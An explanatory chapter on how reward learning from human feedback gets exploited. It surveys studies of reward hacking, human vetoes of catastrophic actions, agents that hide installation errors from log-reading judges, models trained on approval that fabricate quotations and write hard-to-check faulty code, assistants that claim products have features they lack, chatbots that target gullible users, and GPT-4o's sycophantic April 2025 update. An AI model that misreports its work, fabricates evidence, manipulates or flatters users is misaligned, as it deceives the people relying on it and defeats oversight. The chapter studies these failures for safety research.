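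In a test on safety, the starting policy had learned from examples of seven kinds of harm and the reward model from eight, with only one kind in common. The fresh labels came from a larger reward model or GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rather than from people. On a scale where lower means safer, training on the original reward model gave a score of 3.92. With the larger model's labels, refitting the reward model on randomly chosen answers gave −0.64, and refitting it on the same number of high-conflict answers gave −2.90. With GPT-4o's labels, the scores were −1.46 and −3.53. In a second test, on helpfulness, where higher is better, the larger model's labels gave 1.03 with random answers and 3.36 with high-conflict ones.

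Liu and colleagues stress that the strictest threshold selected the fewest answers and gave the best results. But randomly chosen labels also worked better in those smaller batches, so some of that gain did not come from targeting. The fair comparison is between equal numbers of targeted and random labels, and targeted labels did better every time.

Searching for conflicts also misses bad answers that the starting policy often gives and the reward model overrates, because the two agree and the conflict score is low. Liu and colleagues accept this because they assume a strong starting policy whose usual answers are generally trustworthy. Yet optimisation can make these bad answers more common with little change in KL divergence, so it would be sensible to reserve some labels for answers chosen at random.

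### Repairing a hand-written reward

People can also use the loop to patch a reward that someone wrote by hand. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the original reward and learn a correction to add to it:

repaired reward = hand-written reward + correction

The correction starts at zero. In each round, an agent trains on the current repaired reward, and the judge compares its runs with runs from a reference policy, such as a simple rule or an older system. A neural network then fits the correction to all the comparisons so far. If the hand-written reward already ranks a pair correctly, the fitting rule pushes the correction towards zero for both runs. If it ranks the pair wrongly, the rule pushes the correction towards zero only for the better run, so most of the change lowers the worse run's score.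 This is based on the assumption that rewards usually fail by overrating a few kinds of behaviour. That assumption may be wrong, so the pressure towards zero fades over the rounds.

The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks with known exploits:

- A planner for pandemic restrictions kept strict lockdowns in place even at low infection rates, because the reward left out their political cost.
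- An insulin controller sacrificed the patient's health to save money.
- Self-driving cars blocked a motorway slip road so that other cars could not merge, which kept the average speed high.
- A gardening agent went to a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes looked watered, and left some of them dry.

The method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, in all four tasks. After only two updates, it was well ahead in three tasks and level with the best alternative in the traffic task. The final agents also outperformed the reference policies. Even a reference policy with random settings was good enough, since it only has to provide a contrast with the exploit.

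Drawing the two runs from different policies helped. A rival method that drew both from the current agent learned less from the same number of comparisons in three of the tasks, even when it used the researchers' fitting rule, as the table of informative pairs would suggest. But showing the exploit to the judge was not enough. The researchers' method did worse with the standard fitting rule, because the correction then rewarded poor actions that the reference policy happened to take.

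Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that if the agent's behaviour stops changing from one round to the next, the agent is at least as good as the reference policy. Roughly, the judge has by then compared the agent's runs with the reference runs, and the repaired reward matches those judgements. If the reference policy were better, the repaired reward would score it higher and the agent would have changed. The proof assumes a judge who never errs and compares every possible pair, which no human panel could do.

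How long such a repair lasts depends on the task. New agents trained on the repaired rewards did reliably well, unlike the agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained on frozen models. Longer training also did no harm in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but the insulin controller eventually got worse. The labels were again simulated, with some random error. A human judge would have to compare whole runs, and one insulin run contains 5,760 steps.

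### Vetoes on single actions

The loop corrects an exploit only after the policy has used it, which is too late if a single use does serious harm. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) had a person watch every frame of an Atari game and block catastrophic actions before they took effect. The person substituted a safe action, and the agent received a penalty for the attempt. After about four and a half hours, a neural network trained on the person's decisions took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. The researchers set this *blocker* to be overcautious, since a missed catastrophe is worse than a needless veto.

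The experiments used catastrophes that an agent could avoid at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the games. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 per frame, down from 0.005 |

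In Pong, the blocker also stopped agents of other designs, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, the catastrophes were more varied. The first blocker worked early in training, but much later the agent found situations the blocker failed to recognise, and deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The learned blocker is another fixed model of human judgement, and a reinforcement learner can search for its errors just as it can for a reward model's. Saunders and colleagues suggest that people resume oversight periodically as the agent's behaviour changes.

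Agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but had no blocker to veto their actions, had far fewer catastrophes but never stopped having them. In Pong, the cause seems to have been forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a forbidden action kept fluctuating between one in a billion and 0.3. An agent that avoids a mistake for long enough has no recent experience of the penalty, so the blocker has to remain in place.

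The human time needed to train a blocker is

time = seconds per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, the overseer needed about 4.4 hours, at 0.8 seconds per frame, to see 120 attempted catastrophes. This was short because the untrained agent attempted one every 166 frames, or every few minutes of the overseer's time. An agent that already avoided most catastrophes, with one attempt in 100,000 frames, would have taken 110 days to provide as many examples. For Montezuma's Revenge, if walking off any ledge counted as a catastrophe, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year, because the agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. Searching for catastrophes in a simulator would shorten the wait, provided that the simulated ones resemble the real ones.

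Robotics researchers have since used people's interventions in several other ways, for instance by treating the moment a person takes over as a negative reward. Most of these systems still rely on the operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the right action. *UniIntervene++* (2026) assigns all three tasks to a second agent, which keeps learning alongside the robot's policy, unlike the Atari blocker, which stayed fixed. A person can still take over if the second agent fails.

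## Faults that the judge cannot see

New human judgements correct an exploit only if the judges recognise it. When the simulated robot hand moved between the camera and the object, the people rating it mistook this for a real grasp. Moving a hand in front of an object is presumably much easier to learn than picking it up, and an optimiser that earns the same reward for both gets no extra reward for learning to grasp.

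OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to estimate. The evaluators could then see the fault and mark it down. This repair was simple because the researchers had noticed the trick and could work out what information the evaluators lacked. When evaluators judge a long program or a summary of a document they have not read, nobody may know what information they need.

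### A judge who sees only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a formal account of such judges. Let s be everything that happens in one run of an AI system and G(s) the run's true value to the person in charge. The judge sees only an observation o, such as a log or a video, and has to guess which runs could have produced it. The run's apparent value is the average over those guesses:

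apparent value of s = Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′)

where B(s′ | o) is the probability that the judge gives to run s′ after seeing o. When comparing two runs, the judge chooses by their apparent values, with the difference setting the odds as in an ordinary reward model. Given unlimited comparisons, RLHF therefore recovers the apparent value, and the policy it ranks highest is the one whose runs look best on average. Lang and colleagues call their assumptions about the judge optimistic, since real people are less consistent.

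A judge can overestimate a run or underestimate it, and each error gives rise to a failure. Both definitions compare the trained policy with a reference policy, here the one that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the judge overestimates the trained policy's runs by more, on average, and that they look better.
- *Overjustification* means that the judge underestimates the trained policy's runs by less, on average, but that they are truly worse. The policy has given up some real value to make a good impression.

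Lang and colleagues prove that if a policy is the best in the judge's eyes but not in fact, at least one of the two must be present. The proof applies when the same events always produce the same observation, and the idea behind it is short. On average,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

If the trained policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, its apparent value minus its true value must be larger than the same difference for the best policy. That requires more overestimation, which is called deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is called overjustification. Neither definition requires the policy to intend anything.

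In their first example, an agent installs software while the judge sees only a log. The next step is to install CUDA, a toolkit for Nvidia's graphics chips. The agent can install it normally, install it with error messages suppressed, or skip it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all attempts succeed, and that a success is worth 10 and appears in the log either way. A failure with an error message is worth −4, a failure that the user doesn't know about is worth −6, and skipping the step is worth 0. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the judge thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it skipped the step. Such a log therefore appears to be worth 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2.

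| Agent's choice | Average true value | Average apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Install, show errors | 3 | 3 |
| Install, hide errors | 2 | 4.4 |
| Skip the step | 0 | −1.2 |

Training on this judge's choices produces an agent that hides its errors. The agent would show them only if the judge believed that more than two-thirds of silent logs hid a failure, because only then would a silent log look worse than an error message. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on an example of this kind, the agents switched behaviour exactly where the theory had predicted.

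Once the agent always hides its errors, every silent log conceals a failure, so the judge ought to become more suspicious. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaves would give correct feedback on average, even without watching it. Real judges know much less, but developers could at least check a sample of silent logs and tell the judges how many had concealed a failure.

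A judge's suspicion can also lead the agent to behave worse. In the second example, the agent installs NumPy, a library for numerical computing, and the log is silent when the installation succeeds. The agent can add an option that prints every detail of a successful installation, but this clutters the log and lowers the value of a success from 10 to 9. A silent log may now mean a success or a skipped step. With the other numbers unchanged, a judge who thinks a silent log has only a 20% chance of being a success values it at 2. A normal installation then has an apparent value of −1 and a cluttered one 2.5, although their true values are 3 and 2.5. The agent learns to clutter the log, which is overjustification. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

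A more trusting judge makes the outcome worse for the user in this example. If the judge thinks silence means success half the time, the judge values a silent log at 5, and the agent does best by skipping the installation. No amount of trust makes a normal installation look best, because skipping produces the same silent log without the risk of an error message. With these numbers, the user loses half a point if the judge is suspicious and 3 points if the judge is trusting.

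Developers who know what the judge saw and believed can correct for it when they fit the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed to find the best policy. It succeeded in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the case of hidden errors, where a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was suppressing messages, so no number of comparisons can establish how much the judge would mind the suppression. The correction also requires knowing the judge's beliefs, which are mostly unknown when people judge real work.

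### What happened with real evaluators

The theorem applies to policies that fully maximise what the judge sees. Wen and colleagues used 45 evaluators and two tasks to measure how far ordinary training moves policies in that direction.

The first task used QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. A language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, or word pieces, and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but reading all of it would take most people about a quarter of an hour. People working without a time limit had established the correct answers.

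In the second task, a model wrote short programs for problems from APPS, a set of programming challenges. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests that came with the problem, 34 on average.

The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers had also trained a larger group and dropped people who were careless or simply agreed with the model, so those who remained were probably harder to fool than an average rater.

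Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, using different reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments, and the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare replies from two models. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. In a pilot study, evaluators had relied on an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The correlation between the two-test check and the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between evaluators.

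For each task the evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions, from before and after training, without knowing which model had produced them.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
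| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely moved. For the Chatbot Arena reward, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) puts the change at −1.8, beside the rise of 9.4 in approval.

The researchers calculated the false positive rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase cannot come from a change in which questions the model failed. The evaluators approved wrong outputs more often on the same questions.

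An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. If half of the answers are correct, evaluators approved wrong answers about 17 percentage points more often than right ones, whereas before training they had favoured right answers by about 14 points. The approval-rate condition had failed, and selecting further answers by these evaluators' approval would have made the average answer worse.

Error rates rose for most evaluators, so the result did not depend on a few gullible people. The share was 71% and 76% in the two question-answering settings and 90% in programming, though the last figure comes from only ten people. The evaluators also kept trying. They used the full three minutes on the answers of both models, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540).

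As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness and had people evaluate outputs for 160 of the questions. This time correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than before. Most of the effect therefore depends on what is rewarded, not on reinforcement learning by itself.

### How wrong outputs became convincing

Before training, the question-answering model often undermined its own wrong answers. It would start by defending one choice and end by defending the other, or cite a passage irrelevant to the question. After training, it argued for one answer throughout, and its reasoning errors were subtler.

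Both versions invented evidence, but the trained model did it more convincingly. For a question about whether open-access publishing would increase publishers' funds, it supported the wrong answer with what looked like quotations, including economists' names and dollar estimates. An evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was right. The trained model also picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could fool even an evaluator who looked them up.

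In programming tasks, the trained model's errors were more often in places where evaluators seldom looked. Evaluators often began by searching for code that would crash on unusual inputs, such as code that refers to an item before the start of a list, and the trained model wrote less of it. Its faulty programs also had fewer separate functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators who could not follow the code relied on tests, usually simple ones that training had taught the model to pass. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but evaluators could easily find its mistake because the code was clearly organised.

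Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the faults with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified faulty programs written by a model that researchers deliberately trained to sabotage code. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing on the outputs of their own experiment. A method that catches deliberately trained deception may therefore miss errors that become convincing as a by-product of training.

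### What the models could see during training

In 2025, three researchers who had intended to build on this experiment published a critique of its code. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they argue that the experiment shows little about how strongly ordinary RLHF has this effect, because the models lacked the information they needed to be right.

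During training, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. It could score how persuasive an argument sounded but could not check it. The policy received only the first 482 tokens of the passage, about a tenth of the average length. When the critics used GPT-4o to assess whether these fragments contained enough to settle the question, it classified 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples as insufficient.

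The policy could therefore seldom earn reward by finding the right answer, which left only its argument to improve. The model chose answer B 88.5% of the time even before reinforcement learning, and the trained policy chose it about 98% of the time when the critics ran the original code themselves.

The programming task had a milder form of the same problem. The code cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens and limited programs to the same length. Roughly a third of the descriptions were cut off. The critics suggest that this may have rewarded dense code, which is harder to read, but they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect on programs.

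They then reran the question-answering experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward. With the original code, the proxy reward again rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. In the corrected version, they gave the whole passage to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 can only take in shorter texts, so they replaced it with the newer Llama 3.1 as the policy. They also had the policy write its reasoning before its answer, and rewrote the instructions to the reward model. A further run kept the new policy and instructions but withheld the passage again.

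| Version | Text available to the policy | Text available to the reward model | Accuracy as the proxy reward rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | First 482 tokens | None | Fell slightly, to about 50% |
| New policy and instructions | Short fragment | None | Stayed near chance, without the earlier fall |
| New policy, instructions and full text | Whole passage | Whole passage | Rose to about 70% |

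Learning to answer rather than guess depended on access to the passage. But accuracy did not fall even in the run without the full text, so either the newer model or the new instructions must have prevented the fall. The critics did not test these two changes separately. They regard the absence of the fall as a sign that the original result is fragile, whichever change was responsible.

In a reply that the critics published with their analysis, the original researchers said that the flaws in the reward model were part of the design, meant to simulate poor supervision. They said a reward model without the passage represents a person who lacks the time to check every answer against a long document. They also pointed out that common reinforcement learning software cuts off long texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. Their main point was that they had never instructed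 a model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They accepted that where unintended deception begins is debatable, but stood by their description.

In answer to the point about supervision, the critics pointed out that the judges in the earlier experiment, which supplied the human verdicts, also couldn't see the full story but had help, such as debates between models and a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. Without such help, a judge who cannot see the story has almost no evidence. The critics also complained that the paper mentions none of this, which is not quite fair. A table in its appendix lists the inputs to the policy and the reward model, and no passage is among them. But the table doesn't report that the code cut texts short, and few readers would have drawn the right conclusion from it.

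The critics did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so the measured false positive rates stand. People approved many more wrong outputs after training, although they tried as hard as before. But in question answering, the policy mostly lacked the information it needed to answer, and the reward model it was trained on could not identify the correct answer. The rates are good evidence that optimisation can teach a model to give persuasive wrong answers in these conditions, but we can infer little from them about how often this happens when a developer gives both models the relevant text.

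The critics' rerun also leaves open whether training makes errors harder for evaluators to recognise. At 70% accuracy, 30% of the model's answers are still wrong, and nobody has measured how convincing those answers are. If people approved them at the original experiment's starting rate of 46.7%, 14% of all answers would be wrong but approved, compared with 23% before training, when half of the answers were wrong. If the approval rate for wrong answers instead rose to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment, the figure would be 21%. Users would then see slightly fewer approved errors than before training, but would be much worse at recognising any particular error.

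Both sides also left untested the situation that many developers face. In the original experiment neither model had the passage, and in the corrected one both did. In practice, the policy often has the whole document, database or program, while the raters have a few minutes and see a small part. Lang and colleagues' theory assumes this imbalance. Researchers could test it on QuALITY by giving the policy the full passage, training the reward model on verdicts from people with a three-minute limit, and having new evaluators judge the answers under the same limit. They would need to report how often the evaluators approved right answers as well as wrong ones.

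### When the policy has the facts and the judge does not

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with an imbalance of this kind, although the experiment did not measure evaluators' error rates. In a simulated shop, a customer asks an assistant for a product with a certain feature, such as an 8K screen. The assistant has a table of the products' features, but the customer can see only the prices.

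The researchers took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios and varied whether the assistant's table listed the feature as present, listed it as absent, or left the entry blank. They compared language models before and after RLHF that optimised for customers' immediate satisfaction, using another language model to classify what the assistant claimed. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature.

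| Entry in the assistant's table | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Satisfaction rose along with the false claims. The share of replies with the top rating increased by 48%, to more than 80%.

After training, the assistant's claims were almost worthless as evidence. If half of such products have the feature, a customer who heard from the assistant that a product had it could be 88% confident in the claim before training, but only 59% after. The customer cannot detect this change from a single conversation, because true and false claims sound the same and the customer cannot see the product information.

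The assistant had the correct entry in its input when it made false claims about products that lacked the feature, so ignorance cannot explain those claims. Liang and colleagues also asked the assistant multiple-choice questions about the products and used the probabilities it gave to the answers to estimate its beliefs. After RLHF, its claims to customers followed these estimates much less closely, but the estimates had not become much less accurate. RLHF therefore seems to have changed what the assistant reported more than what it could work out.

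The rise was even steeper where the entry was blank, a situation similar to that of Wen and colleagues' policy, which had only a fragment of text. The two experiments suggest that missing information makes convincing errors more likely but is not necessary for them, because it can be enough that the person giving approval cannot check.

The experiment used small models and an artificial shop, which limits how far the result extends. The assistant's reward depended on a customer who knew only the price and rated the conversation immediately. Many real customers would eventually see what they had bought, and a rating given after that would penalise the false claim.

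### Errors that are left after training for accuracy

People can become worse at catching a model's errors even when the model isn't trained on human approval. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained newer models that describe images, rewarding them only for correct answers. Descriptions of this kind can contain obvious mistakes, such as calling a cloudy sky clear, and elusive ones, such as calling a boat wooden when the picture doesn't make clear what it is made of.

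Ten people judged whether sentences written by LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, a model with 8 billion parameters, matched the images they were paired with. They saw 100 images for each version of the model and did not know which version had written the sentences, all of which contained an error. Their false positive rate, the share of these sentences they accepted as correct, rose from 30% before the model was trained for accuracy to 40% afterwards.

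The most likely reason is that training first removes the errors that are easy to spot. The model's error rate fell by 58% on questions that people find easy to check and by 36% on elusive ones. If both kinds of question are equally common, the elusive ones account for 59% of the model's errors before training and 69% after. The remaining errors can therefore be harder to spot even if the model has not become any better at persuading people.

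Wen and colleagues measured a different process. They compared wrong outputs on the same questions, so their false positive rates could rise only if the outputs became more convincing. Pang and colleagues compared whatever errors each version made. A developer who sees the false positive rate rise has to work out which process caused it, because more convincing errors make the model more misleading, while a change in which errors it makes can accompany a large improvement. In Pang and colleagues' study, overall accuracy on the test set had risen from 61% to 77%.

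The same study tried to counter the effect by punishing some errors more than others. Volunteers had first judged the examples, five people to each, with a limit of 20 seconds. If a is the share who judged an example correctly, a wrong answer from the model cost it an extra penalty proportional to

1 − a

so mistakes that most people would miss cost the most. During training the method raised or lowered the overall strength of the penalty to keep the weighted errors near a fixed limit. With this reward people caught 77.2% of the errors in the model's descriptions, and accuracy rose slightly further, to 79%.

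The study used only 100 sentences for each version, so the difference between 70% and 60% could have a standard error of up to about 7 points, and the drop after ordinary training might be chance. The difference between 60% and 77.2% is less likely to be chance, but its cause is uncertain. Under the same assumption as before, elusive questions still made up about 66% of the model's errors, more than the original 59%, yet people caught more errors than they had originally.

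Wen and colleagues measured human error before and after training on human approval, but neither experiment with a newer model repeats that measurement. To calculate *a* for the penalty used by Pang and colleagues, developers must already know which answers are right and must let people try to judge them without that knowledge. Their images provided the right answers, but many tasks do not, and developers cannot calculate *a* for faults that no one has yet found.

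## Outputs that people approve although they are harmed by them

A student who approves a faulty program after ten minutes of testing is mistaken about the program, and would reject it on learning which tests it fails. People also approve outputs that they understand but that do them no good. Someone who has treated a friend badly may ask a chatbot for advice, read that they did nothing wrong, and click the thumbs-up. The chatbot's reply is an example of *sycophancy*, which means telling people what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. Approval rewards the optimiser in both cases, but the remedies differ.

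### Whether more information would change the verdict

One could tell these failures apart by asking whether the judge would change their verdict if they had more information about the output when judging it. This information can include whether the claims are true, what the output leaves out, and what the system tells other people in the same position. It does not include what the judge learns later from living with the result.

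A judge who has not read an article may approve a false answer about it. Nearly everyone would withdraw their approval after seeing the passage that contradicts the answer, so the judge misperceived the answer.

Explaining how an addictive output works usually doesn't stop users from approving of it. Suppose a companion chatbot ends every message with a hint of a story to come, and a user keeps reading until three in the morning. Telling the user that the hints prolong the conversation may change nothing, because they can already see that. They like each message, and the harm comes from the lost sleep.

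Flattery can win approval with or without misleading people. The person who asked about the friend may believe that the chatbot weighed both sides, and may take back the thumbs-up on learning that it sides with almost everyone. Another person knew they wanted comfort and would give the thumbs-up again even after learning this.

For a group of judges, the test measures the proportion who approve an output because they misperceive it. If 80% approve the output and only 50% of a similar group approve it after seeing the full facts, misperception accounts for 30 percentage points. The remaining 50% is not in itself evidence of harm, since fully informed people approve good outputs too. The test can sort approvals of a harmful output by cause, but other evidence is needed to show that the output is harmful.

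More time, better tools and clearer displays help when more information would change the judge's verdict. Otherwise, developers have to ask the judge a different question, ask someone else, or ask at another time.

### Annotators follow instructions and users follow their liking

The contractors who ranked outputs for OpenAI followed written guidelines and were paid to read carefully. An annotator comparing two replies to a stranger about a quarrel also gets no personal pleasure from the one that takes the stranger's side. Training on such labels rewards whatever the guidelines ask for, to the extent that annotators can recognise it.

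Users give feedback only when they choose to. They often know things that no annotator could, such as whether a suggested repair fixed their bicycle. But sycophantic replies flatter the users themselves, so training on their feedback directly rewards flattery.

Annotators can also approve such outputs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* summarises earlier research on existing preference data, which found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. Instructions can also ask annotators to favour what pleases users. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta trained the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and their rankings supplied the main reward. Annotators who follow such an instruction will favour a reply that keeps a lonely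 user talking, whether or not the conversation helps them.

Users also reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, so the model can adapt its reply to the person who will rate it. It normally has little information about individual annotators, so an exploit has to work on annotators in general.

### From simulated users to real ones

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already undergone safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

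In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to take drugs or steal, and rewarded it for encouraging them. The information test separates these cases because a user who knew the booking had failed would withdraw the thumbs-up, while the user who wanted encouragement had already seen the whole reply and liked it.

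Not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging theft, so the researchers made only 2% of users easily swayed and described them to the model as gullible or overdependent. The model learned to encourage those users while giving the other 98% suitable advice. It still did so when it was not told which users were gullible.

Even a group this small matters because targeting it increases the reward. Suppose each user gives +1 to the reply they like and −1 to the other. Giving everyone honest advice gets an average reward of 0.96, giving everyone encouragement gets −0.96, and adapting the reply to the user gets 1. Targeting adds only 0.04 to the average reward, but no user's rating counts against it.

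The safeguards worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples reduced the harm only a little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false claims about bookings, but the assistant then discouraged users from booking. When only 2% of users were easily swayed, the model scored the same on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

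Williams and colleagues simulated their users and wrote the gullible ones themselves, so the experiment shows what an optimiser can find if such users exist. Meta has since trained models on real users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that predicts whether a user of Meta's chatbot will react to a reply with a heart, which happens for about one message in 1,000. They trained three models, giving this prediction a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety, and tested them on randomly assigned users.

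| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one, so the most heavily trained model began saying goodbye to people who had not finished. This fault is easy to notice, but it accounts for only about 7% of the additional hearts if the extra goodbyes were as popular as the old ones. The main change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts don't measure whether that benefited anyone.

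The damage was far milder than in the simulations, but the researchers also rewarded helpfulness and safety, and they did not report looking for targeting. The heart predictor sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people seldom react to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so the safety reward had to compensate.

Nie and colleagues were more cautious. They used predictions of thumbs-ups and of continued conversation to choose training examples, but judged them unsuitable as a direct reward, partly because they reproduced sycophancy. In week-long trials with real users, seven of eight released versions raised engagement. The exception was version 12. The reward model scored it higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time on user conversations, but a measure of how deeply people engaged fell by 2.9%. The trials thus showed that the reward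 model had mispredicted users' behaviour, but they could not detect whether greater engagement was bad for users.

### How a slight leaning towards agreement grows

A small preference for agreement can have a large effect once training multiplies it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief. Let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree with it. With r as the reward and β as the weight of the KL penalty, the ideal result of RLHF is

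change in agreement = p(1 − p) · (M₁ − M₀) / Z

where M₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over answers that agree, M₀ is the same average over answers that do not, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement grows exactly when M₁ exceeds M₀.

Suppose that 30% of answers agree with the user at the start and that the reward model scores agreement half a point higher than correction. Training with β = 1 raises agreement to 41%, and training with β = 0.1 raises it to 98%. Shapira and colleagues observe that a policy confident of the facts is almost safe, because p(1 − p) is close to zero, where p is the share of answers that agree. This holds under gentle optimisation (β = 1), which raises an initial 1% to 1.6%, but β = 0.1 raises it to 60%.

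A reward model can score corrections higher on average and still lead to more agreement. Suppose every correction scores 1, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0.6, and the tenth, which is especially charming, scores 3.6. Agreement then averages only 0.9. With β = 10, the share of agreeing answers falls very slightly from 30%, but with β = 1 it rises to 46%, because the exponential gives the charming answers much more weight. Checking that annotators prefer honest corrections on average therefore can't rule out an increase in agreement.

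Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents sycophancy from increasing. Their definition of sycophancy requires the user's belief to be false, so it suits questions about geography better than questions about whether to leave a marriage.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

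The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including fresher data, a new way of using memory from earlier conversations, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose, for example, that the main reward scores a flattering reply 0.5 below a candid one, and users' approval scores it 1 above. The flattering reply scores higher overall only when approval carries more than a third of the total weight. Two changes that each shift a fifth of the weight to approval would therefore pass if tested separately, but together they would favour flattery. What happened inside OpenAI is less certain, because the company called its explanation an early assessment and reported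 no training run that left out only the thumbs reward.

Before the release, three sets of results were available:

- Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like the update. OpenAI looked at thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.
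- Expert testers, who spend long periods talking to each new model, did not name sycophancy. Some worried about tone and style, and some said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI followed the users' judgment and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, its monitoring had clearly shown the problem. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

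The A/B test failed because it measured nearly the same thing as the thumbs reward. Users' clicks were held out from training, but they could show only that the model had learned to please people.

The expert testers did better. They compared the model's behaviour with a written account of how it should behave. They also saw many replies where a user might see a few, which matters for flattery as it did for the goblins. Even so, only some of them gave a warning, and it was faint. Judging how far to trust such a feeling requires knowing how often testers had it about updates that turned out well, which OpenAI does not report.

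Two days of monitoring after release, including feedback from users, led OpenAI to end the episode. The company does not say which signals were decisive. Users as a group may well have noticed in a weekend what the small trial had missed, but by then the update had reached everyone. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases based on testers' concerns even when A/B results look good.

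### What flattering advice does to people

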